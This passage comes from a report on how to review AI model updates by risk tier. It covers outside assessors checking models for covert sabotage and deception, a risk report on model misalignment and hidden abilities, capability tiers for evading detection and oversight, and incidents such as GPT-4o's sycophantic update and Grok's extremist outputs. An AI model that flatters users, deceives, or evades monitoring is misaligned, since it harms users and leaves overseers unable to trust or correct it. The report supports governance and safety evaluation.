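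Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and findings would lapse automatically when those conditions change. Occasional deep audits would cover things that change slowly, such as safety culture, while major releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews. This arrangement suits frequent updates much better than an annual certificate does. To keep auditors from getting too close to the companies they audit, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.

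#### Embedded assessors

OpenAI is trying a closer form of outside review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organizations whose staff will work with access to OpenAI's internal systems. The table combines details from the organizations' announcements and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
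|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
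| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut) | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, it can report which requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions, and the full report goes to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

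Critics say this falls well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that nobody has access to the company's internal messages and that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. Access to employees matters because they often know which questions an outsider has failed to ask. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can request further conversations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

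Anthropic has gone further on access by giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessment team, and it kept no veto over their published risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But outsiders may still see little of what the assessors saw. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster.

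For a Tier 4 release, the hospital needs to see the evidence more than the public does. Under a confidentiality agreement, the developer could share the unredacted results for the hospital's own patients without exposing how it trains models.

None of these programs reviews individual behavior changes for their effects on a particular service. OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, and a four-month assessment can't be finished before each update when updates ship every two weeks. Outside reviewers would have to examine the developer's process and test cases at longer intervals, and review individually the few changes that reach Tier 4.

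### Whether a developer can meet the top tier

Anthropic's attempt to argue that its models pose little catastrophic risk shows how hard it is to complete a full safety case. The company's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims about misalignment, meaning models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. It claims, for example, that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also lists its own weak points, including that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

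METR reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted the text, but did neither.

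An argument that relies on a model's limited ability gets weaker as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that the field has no settled way to measure the risk. Cotra therefore thinks outside investigators should focus on producing and publishing new evidence, working more like scientists than like auditors checking a finished case. If that is right, a Tier 4 review of catastrophic misalignment would seem more rigorous today than it is, and adding more sign-offs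 would not fix this.

The triage update is easier to judge. Hospitals know what a missed heart attack is, clinicians can usually agree on whether a rating was wrong, and the old model provides a baseline. A developer could meet most of Tier 4's requirements for the claim that the new version is no worse than the old one, but could not show that none of a million patients will ever receive a dangerous suggestion.

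One reply to these gaps is that an incomplete argument can still support a limited release. OpenAI implicitly takes this view by continuing to train models while it works toward full safety cases. The triage assistant's test results support it too. After 30,000 clean trials, the developer can be 95 percent confident that dangerous dose suggestions occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. That limit allows an average of up to 100 dangerous suggestions across a million patients, but only up to 0.2 among the 2,000 patients on one ward, where the chance of even one is at most about 18 percent.

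As with the small clinic, each patient on the ward faces no less risk, so the hospital should add protection for them, such as having a second nurse check every rating below urgent. The reply is much weaker for a model that might evade its developers' control, because having few users does little to limit what such a model could do.

If the triage assistant receives Tier 4 approval despite gaps in its evidence, the approval should specify the ward, the maximum number of patients, the extra checks and the date permission ends. It should also specify the result that would end permission sooner, such as nurses catching fewer than 85 percent of planted errors.

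## Handling general-purpose models that serve many deployments

The developer in the running example knows that its model runs a writing aid, a refund agent and a triage assistant, so it can rate all three. Developers of general-purpose models rarely know all their models' deployments, because customers choose them and use the models for many tasks. Anyone with an account can connect the model to a hospital's records or a law firm's filing system without telling the developer.

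General-purpose models pose a serious problem for tiered review because an update to a shared model can reach every deployment at once. If the highest-stakes use determines the tier, and someone is always using the model for something high-stakes, every update requires top-tier review.

### The worst-use argument in numbers

Let p be the share of deployments in the highest consequence class, and n the number of deployments that an update reaches. If the deployments are independent, the chance that the update reaches at least one in the highest class is:

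1 − (1 − p)^n

The table assumes that 1 deployment in 1,000 is in the highest class, which is an illustrative figure.

| Deployments reached | Chance of reaching at least one in the highest class | Average number in the highest class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 10 |

Real deployments are not independent, because a company that runs one triage tool may well run ten. Suppose the 1,000 deployments belong to 100 companies with ten each, and 1 company in 1,000 uses the model only for high-class work. The average share of high-class deployments is the same as before, but the update now has only a 9.5 percent chance of reaching at least one. This helps a small developer, but an update from a developer with 10,000 such customers is still almost certain to reach a high-class deployment.

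Checking a sample of customers wouldn't rule out deployments in the highest class either. If a developer examines 500 deployments at random and finds none in that class, it can be 95 percent confident only that the share is below about 0.6 percent, or 60 in every 10,000 deployments.

The argument assumes that an update has a single tier and reaches everyone at once. In the matrix, each update gets a separate tier for each deployment, so the writing aid can take a new version while the hospital stays on the old one. A general chatbot is harder to divide because the same product serves people who want a recipe and people deciding whether to call an ambulance.

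### High-stakes questions in general chatbots

More than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week, and over 40 million ask every day.

Many of these questions carry little risk. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) mentions people who decode medical bills or appeal insurance denials, but also people who diagnose themselves or manage their own care when they can't easily see a doctor. In a survey in OpenAI's report, 55 percent of 1,042 US adults who had used AI for healthcare in the previous three months had used it to check or explore symptoms, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day*. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT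 for healthcare* (the 40 million are actually worldwide) notes that seven in ten health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours. At those hours there is often no nurse or doctor to catch a mistake.

Conversations about a crisis are much rarer but still numerous. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI put the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07 percent, or 560,000 people, and cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

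Fewer figures are available on legal advice. *What ChatGPT Users Want* summarizes a 2025 study by OpenAI and a Harvard economist, which found that practical guidance made up 28.3 percent of conversations, writing 28.1 percent and seeking information 21.3 percent. The study had no separate category for legal questions, which could fall into any of the three. The closest figure is from Becker's Hospital Review, which reports that US users send about 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including questions about claims and billing.

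Nearly all of these numbers come from OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in showing that people rely on ChatGPT, but they would have to be thousands of times too high before a general chatbot could reasonably count as a low-consequence deployment. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 of the daily health users describes an emergency, and that an update causes the model to wrongly reassure another 1% of them. The model would then wrongly reassure 40 more people a day, or almost 15,000 a year.

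### Rating the model by capability

A developer could assign a tier to the model itself, based on its capability, instead of trying to list its deployments. This rating needs no information about customers, and a user can't lower it by lying about what the model is for. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, rate a system on capability, autonomy, field of use and declared purpose. They assign the highest tier that any of the four indicates, so a harmless declared purpose can't lower the result. A frontier model offered as a school tutor would still be in their top tier, which is open only to vetted organizations.

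Capability tiers suit risks from weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), for example, has three tiers in each of three areas. OpenAI published it in May to explain how its practices meet new legal duties, including those under California's frontier AI law, and still uses its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

| Area | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
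|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Gives help comparable to public resources, or technical help with known methods | Greatly helps small organizations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Adds little to what a search engine offers, or gives minor help to experts | Enables people with basic training to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the making of a biological threat by itself |
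| Loss of human control | Does multi-step tasks below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex work and can reliably evade detection | Exceeds top experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out evasion |

A fourth area, harmful manipulation, has no settled tiers yet. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may suit this area better than testing before release. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has sometimes treated the model as if it had. This is the opposite of the Canadian questionnaire's rule for unknown answers.

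But the table also shows why capability tiers can't replace consequence classes. A model that becomes more direct stays in the same place in all three rows. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and warn that a narrow focus on advanced capabilities neglects harm that current models already cause. They expect the most likely insidious harms to come from the combined effect of AI systems in critical fields rather than from one catastrophic misuse.

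### How the frameworks handle updated models

The three largest Western developers all have rules for reassessing a model after they change it, and so does the EU.

OpenAI records its risk assessment for each covered model in a Model Report. For models subject to the EU AI Act, it will reassess the risk and update the report as appropriate if it has reasonable grounds to think that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined." Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a new use or integration that materially raises the risk, and a serious incident. Separately, it may run "light touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed, to help decide whether the model needs more safeguards or a new report. OpenAI does not commit to running these evaluations on every update.

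Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice.

Companies can voluntarily use that code to comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has a broader trigger for updates than the one in OpenAI's summary. A company should update its report if a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances undermines the case for accepting the model's risk. Propensities are tendencies to behave in certain ways, and affordances include the tools and computing power available to the model. If the company makes such a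 change deliberately, it must finish a full assessment before releasing the change.

The Code's six-month exemption for unchanged models likewise mentions propensities and affordances, while OpenAI's version mentions only capabilities. However, OpenAI's document is a public summary of a longer framework, and the full framework may follow the Code more closely.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months rather than with each release. It adds a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full capability assessment before a new frontier model's first outside release, except for some low-risk trials. A later version needs another assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities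 or materially better performance, and if Google believes this could undermine the case for accepting the risk.

| Framework | What leads to a new assessment after an update | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A materially weaker case for accepting severe risk, for example after a change in capabilities | Optional lighter evaluations; a decision every six months on whether to update the report |
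| Anthropic | A public model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analyzed | Risk Reports every three to six months; system cards for new models |
| Google | A material gain in capability that could undermine the case for accepting severe risk | Capability comparisons after a round of post-training |
| European Commission | A materially weaker case for accepting severe risk, including through changed propensities, tools or uses | Lighter evaluations at set points; a new report every six months, with exemptions |

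METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) describes a stricter version, in which a fictional developer runs lighter tests after every phase of post-training and before giving a model new tools. The developer repeats the full assessment whenever capabilities, propensities or configurations change materially. METR wrote the framework to illustrate the EU and Californian rules and does not claim that it would reduce risk to an acceptable level.

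### Ordinary changes that the frameworks leave out

Several behavior changes could do serious harm without making a model any more capable:

- It leaves out the warning that jaw pain can mean a heart attack.
- It reassures a frightened user more readily.
- It agrees with a user who believes that a medicine is poisoning them.
- It takes a firmer line with customers who ask for refunds.

These are all changes in tone or tendency. The model's medical knowledge is unchanged, so a benchmark of it would probably show no difference. Google's capability comparison would give no reason to flag the change, and neither Anthropic's trigger for a separate analysis nor OpenAI's example of changed capabilities would apply. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because of a change of this kind, which made the model flatter users.

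The Code comes closer, since its list of propensities includes unreliable performance and a tendency to produce misinformation, and its examples of risks to consider include public mental health. A regulator could argue that making a chatbot more reassuring to over a million suicidal users is a risk on that scale. The company could reasonably reply that the Code defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and that a much weaker chatbot can also give false reassurance.

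The Code requires a company to report a serious incident within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in someone's death, and within 15 days for serious harm to health. Such an incident can also require a new Model Report. The Code may therefore require a review of an ordinary change only after harm has occurred, and only if someone connects the harm to the model.

These omissions are mostly deliberate. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risks and refers other concerns to its usage policy and research on social effects. Google likewise has separate practices for other risks. The companies may test tone carefully, but their frontier frameworks don't commit them to it.

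Other developers follow much the same pattern. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found that the most common concerns were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. NVIDIA's policy was a partial exception because it included unlawful discrimination at scale and based its risk categories on intended use and level of autonomy as well as capability. Some of the twelve companies have since revised their policies.

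The law has a similar gap. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) points out that the EU AI Act sorts AI systems into several classes by use but general-purpose models into only two, with and without systemic risk. Carey argues that this abandons proportionality, and that a system which turns a model's risk into actual harm may escape close oversight unless it fits one of the act's high-risk classes. A general chatbot that people use for triage could easily escape close oversight in this way.

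### Letting deployers review each version

Another approach is to leave the review to the organizations that deploy the model, because they know how it is used. A hospital can pin its triage assistant to one version of the model, test each new version on its own cases, and switch only if the results are good. The writing aid's owner might switch the day a new version is announced. Each deployment gets its own review tier, and the developer doesn't need a complete list of uses.

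This follows a sensible principle from *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), which assigns each task to organizations that have enough information and ability to do it, or much more of both than others in the chain. Only the hospital can find out whether its nurses still catch errors when the caveats disappear. The European Commission's Code also supports this arrangement by asking developers to keep their model documentation current and to give relevant information to companies that build on the model.

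The arrangement fails when the deployer cannot do the work. The triage comparison in the running example used 1,500 urgent cases. A hospital with 1,000 urgent patients a week collects that many in under two weeks, but the small clinic, with two or three a week, would need more than eleven years. Deployers can solve this by pooling their cases if someone organizes the pool. Together, 600 such clinics see 1,500 urgent patients in one week.

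Developers also retire old versions. As of 2025, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before it retired a public model. That is enough time to replay old cases, but tight for a hospital that must also run an exercise with planted errors, fix what it finds and retrain its nurses. If a hospital stays on one version for a year while the developer updates every two weeks, it must then accept 26 updates at once, so it should compare the first and last versions directly.

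A useful pin has to cover the whole configuration, because a pinned model can still behave differently if the developer changes a filter, a tool or the routing around it. The *Silent Updates* scorecard found that many providers give outsiders no way to confirm what is running. Pinning also delays repairs, so a hospital should be able to take an urgent safety fix after a shorter review of that fix alone.

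Even capable deployers can miss a problem that they share. If an update makes each of 1,000 hospitals miss one more urgent patient a month, no single hospital is likely to notice. Together they miss 12,000 more patients a year. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to look for failures that occur together across high-stakes uses, and only the developer can easily do so. A workable split of duties looks like this:

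| Stage | Developer | Downstream deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | Declares its scope and tests the shared model on common high-stakes cases | Tells the developer its consequence class and critical groups |
| During the review | Keeps the old configuration running, shares results and discloses changes to filters, tools and routing | Replays its own cases and tests its human check |
| Decision | Can stop the release for everyone | Can stop it for its own users |
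| Before retirement | Gives enough notice for the strictest review that a registered deployment needs | Moves to a tested version or another product |

Only deployers that register with the developer should get the longer notice. This gives hospitals a reason to identify themselves, so the developer learns about some of the model's highest-stakes uses.

For a general chatbot, only the developer can do the deployer's part of the review. Someone at home asking about chest pain has no pinned model version and no test cases for checking a new one.

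### Separating the high-consequence uses

If the trouble comes from running every use on the same version, the developer can separate them. It could keep one version for clinical work, update it twice a year after a Tier 4 review, and update the ordinary version every two weeks. Updates to the ordinary version then can't affect the hospital.

In a 2024 plan that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) said it would tailor safeguards to the deployment and its users, after checking how trustworthy a partner was and how beneficial its use would be. The plan concerned misuse, particularly when to adjust safeguards for vetted partners, but the same checks could identify customers who need a slower, more heavily reviewed version.

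Separation works well for customers who sign contracts, but inside a chatbot, a routing program has to identify dangerous conversations from what people write. OpenAI began doing something similar in 2025, sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models.

The router's errors limit this approach. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 conversations in a million are dangerous, and the router catches 95 percent of them while wrongly diverting 2 percent of the rest. It sends 950 dangerous conversations to the special version, along with about 20,000 ordinary ones. The false alarms matter little if the special version also handles ordinary requests, such as recipes, well. The 50 missed conversations matter more, and they are probably ones where the danger is hard to detect. The router can easily catch "I'm having a heart attack," but it may miss someone with the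 same condition who only asks how to stretch a sore jaw after the gym.

The ordinary version must therefore still handle some emergencies safely. A small change to the router could also send thousands of patients to the wrong model, so a developer that moves clinical questions onto a Tier 4 version should put changes to the router in Tier 4 too.

Use limits are the bluntest form of separation. OpenAI's usage policy bars tailored legal or medical advice that requires a license unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Yet tens of millions of people ask ChatGPT about their health every day. The policy may affect what businesses build, but it doesn't keep health questions out of the product, so a developer can't cite it to justify a lower consequence class.

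Strict enforcement would also harm some people. Becker's Hospital Review reports that people in rural US communities send nearly 600,000 healthcare messages a week, and some of them have no doctor nearby. A chatbot that refused every medical question would give no bad advice, but it would also fail to tell some people to go to hospital. By contrast, the developer can require registration before switching on a tool that can order drugs or file court papers, and refusing access to such a tool does much less damage.

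### Setting a high common floor

The last approach is to require every update to a shared model to pass a demanding minimum review, because any update may affect a high-stakes use. Deployments with more at stake require further review. Barrett and colleagues organize their recommendations similarly, with high-priority steps as the minimum and additional guidance beyond them.

A floor is practical because the developer can know what kinds of serious questions people ask without knowing who asks them. The developer could define 20 critical groups of questions, including urgent symptoms, medicine doses, suicide, domestic abuse, legal deadlines and large payments, and compare the old and new versions of the model on each. This is roughly a Tier 2 review in the matrix, except that the groups come from every known use of the model instead of one deployment.

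Testing many groups requires more cases per group than testing one. Suppose an update changes 2 percent of decisions in every group, and the developer must show with 95 percent confidence that the rate of change in each group is below the 5 percent limit. With 300 cases per group, the update has an 85 percent chance of passing in any one group, but only a 4 percent chance of passing in all 20 if results in the groups are independent. With 600 cases per group, the chance of passing in all 20 rises to about 80 percent.

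That makes 12,000 cases, which a computer can quickly run through both versions. About 240 decisions would change, and an expert needs to review only those to judge whether the new answer is worse. A large developer could do this every two weeks.

The floor can't catch every problem, because it tests the model without the hospital's system prompt, patients or nurses, and it can't cover a use that nobody thought of. Long written answers still need their own yes-or-no checks. Teams may also start training the model to pass the 20 groups, which is a reason to replace the cases regularly and keep some secret from the people who make the update.

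A subtler risk is that a high floor becomes the whole review. A developer whose update has passed 12,000 test cases will find it easy to tell a hospital that the update is safe, even though none of those cases involved a nurse. The higher tiers need their own evidence, and a good result on the floor shouldn't count toward the test of the human check.

### The direct-answers update under all four replies

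Capability rating barely helps with the running example, but it should remain as a separate check because work on emergent misalignment showed that narrow training can have broad effects. The other three replies can work together. In this example, the developer has anchored the update to the old model, the explanations for nurses are still untested, and the same model also runs a mass-market chatbot.

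| Product | How the update reaches it | Review tier |
|---|---|---|
| Writing aid | Takes the new version once it passes the common floor | Tier 2 |
| Refund agent | Stays on the old version while the retailer replays past claims | Tier 2 |
| Triage assistant | Stays on a pinned configuration until the developer and hospital both approve | Tier 3 |
| Mass-market chatbot | Has no outside deployer, so the developer must do both parts of the review | Tier 4, or Tier 3 with a narrower scope |

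If later tests showed that the update's reach was contained for the refund agent, the matrix alone would lower that review to Tier 1, but the floor would keep it in Tier 2 because retraining changes the weights that every product shares. A new line in the refund agent's own system prompt could still qualify for Tier 1.

The chatbot's rating comes from the update's declared scope, which is requests to draft or edit text. The worst result in the writing aid is a poor letter, but a chatbot user asking for a draft could be composing a suicide note or answering an eviction notice the night before a deadline. Those requests are within the scope, so the update may change every answer to them, and its reach over the most serious decisions counts as broad. The developer can reach Tier 3 by excluding such requests from the scope, using them as anchor prompts, and showing that the answers have not changed.

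Tier 3 also calls for approval from the downstream deployer, but the chatbot's developer is also its deployer. Outside clinicians, crisis counselors and legal aid lawyers could fill the approval role instead, with the power to block a release. Otherwise, only the people who want the update could speak for the users it might hurt.

So tiering works fairly well for products that the developer can keep on separate versions, but only partly for a general chatbot. A correction to a menu label can still get a light review, but almost any retraining belongs in Tier 3 or 4, whatever its purpose. A developer that retrains every two weeks could reduce the review load by giving the chatbot four combined updates a year and sending the other retrained versions only to products like the writing aid. However, each combined update changes more at once, so reviewers will have a harder time finding which part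 caused a problem.

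## Finding and preventing wrong classifications

A developer that faces a Tier 4 review every time it retrains its chatbot has an incentive to describe the next update as a small change in tone. If reviewers accept that description, the update gets a light review, and nobody looks closely enough to discover the mistake. This is under-classification, which means placing a change or deployment in a lower tier than its real consequences warrant. Over-classification is easier to notice because teams complain when a typo fix waits two weeks for approval.

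Much of the public evidence on under-classification comes from investigations after something went wrong. The four cases below all ended badly, so they help explain how ratings fail but don't show how often they do.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push its nose up. Boeing countered this with MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing on the tail. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, the first design worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the plane's certification, Boeing let MCAS act at lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could act repeatedly, and a wrong reading from a single sensor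 could trigger it. That happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

Contrary to a common account, Boeing did recheck MCAS's hazard rating after giving the system more power in 2016, but the test omitted some of the failure's effects. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by US accident investigators, explains that Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major," two levels below "catastrophic." Pilots tested the hazard again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the rating. The simulation reproduced only the stabilizer's movement. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, and the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. Boeing's own documents recorded that a reaction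 time of more than 10 seconds had made the failure catastrophic in a simulator.

The FAA therefore never gave MCAS the scrutiny it would have given a new and dangerous function. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the certification and found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that the hazard and safety assessments did not consistently keep up with the design. The team believed that FAA specialists would probably have required an issue paper, a document for working through unusual design questions, if they had fully understood MCAS. None of the 737 MAX's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS. Courthouse News reported that FAA staff involved in flight tests knew about the 2016 change, but certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known about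 it.

Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS sound routine. In 2013, employees worried that calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact." They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and a Boeing employee authorized to act for the FAA approved the plan. Boeing says the same record shows that the team decided to keep the name MCAS. The company also says it told regulators many times about the system's wider operating range. The House Transportation Committee accepts that it is difficult to know whether Boeing meant to deceive anyone when it left MCAS out of training manuals.

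A higher rating might not have prevented the crashes, because reviewers who shared Boeing's assumptions about pilots could have examined MCAS at length and still approved it.

### CrowdStrike's content update

CrowdStrike's security software works partly inside the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company updates it. New versions of the program go through automated and manual tests, then go to CrowdStrike's own computers, early adopters and finally everyone. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which tell the program what new attacks look like, went through an automatic validator and were then released without these stages or a customer's choice of timing. CrowdStrike classed them as "configuration data" rather than code.

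The fault began in a program release in February 2024. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new detection feature was designed for 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because the tests and the first four content updates for the feature used a wildcard for the last input. A wildcard matches anything, so the program never read the missing value. On July 19, a content update required the program to check that value. The validator passed the update because it was written as if the program supplied all 21 inputs. The program then tried to read past the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

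CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices by then (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by July 29, ten days later.

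Afterwards, CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for content, gave customers control over when they receive it, and hired two outside firms to review the code.

This case is weaker evidence for heavy review than it first appears. The February release introduced the missing-input fault even though it had gone through the full process for code. Putting the July update through the same process would probably have limited the crashes, since CrowdStrike's own computers would have received it first, but that process had already missed the underlying fault once. Judging the lighter process fairly also requires counting the attacks that fast updates stopped.

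### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main training signal that had kept the model from flattering people.

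| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 24 | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| April 25 | The release is complete, and two days of monitoring begin |
| April 27 | OpenAI concludes that the behavior is wrong and changes the system prompt late that night as a quick remedy |
| April 28 | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| May 2 | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

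OpenAI had expected "a fairly subtle update," so it made no announcement. In review, the update did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), and its rules did not treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. It released the update because the measured results were good, and later called this "the wrong call."

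The new version validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI does not estimate in either account how many people the update hurt. It calls its explanation an early assessment, so the thumbs-up signal may not have been the main cause. OpenAI says it did not announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it does not say that this expectation affected its choice of tests.

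OpenAI promised to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add sycophancy tests to its release process, and improve its other tests. It said it would sometimes offer early versions to volunteers, and would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to draw out flattery had fallen from 14.5 percent to under 6 percent. This suggests that OpenAI was now measuring the problem and had reduced it. It is weaker evidence for the promise that matters most for classification, that a tester's doubts can stop an update with good scores. The best evidence for that would be a record of launches that OpenAI delayed because of testers' doubts.

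### xAI's Grok

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, someone changed its system prompt, and it began bringing up theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI called the change unauthorized and said its review process for prompts "was circumvented," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. IT-Online reported that the company promised more checks on prompt changes and began publishing Grok's prompts for public comment.

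Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model received a post. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update had accidentally restored some old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "politically correct" people and one to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. The second instruction led Grok to echo extremists. The update was live for 16 hours. xAI later told members of Congress that this code was at fault, not the language model itself, according to Jewish Insider.

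Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to a second possible cause. A few days earlier, xAI had deliberately edited Grok's public prompt to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Both changes may have contributed.

In the May incident, an employee got around xAI's review for prompts, so it was not really a misclassification. In July, by xAI's account, the instructions came in through ordinary code, so a reviewer who checked only edits to the prompt file would have missed them. Publishing the prompt likewise helps only if the published file contains every instruction the model receives.

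A Senate task force (2025) asked xAI which checks it had added after May and whether the later updates had followed a different process. In its July statement, xAI explained which lines caused the trouble, but not what review the code had received. It is therefore unclear whether someone rated the change too low or nobody rated it. xAI later deleted the instructions and added monitoring and new steps before release, according to News From The States.

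### Why the ratings were wrong

The type of file being changed is a poor guide to how the change will affect the running system. CrowdStrike chose the review path by file type, and xAI's trouble in July shows how easily instructions can arrive in a file that nobody thinks of as a prompt. Sorting by file type is tempting because engineers already keep code, settings and prompts in different places. If the hospital's triage assistant reads its urgency rules from a spreadsheet, though, an edit to one cell can matter more than a month of programming.

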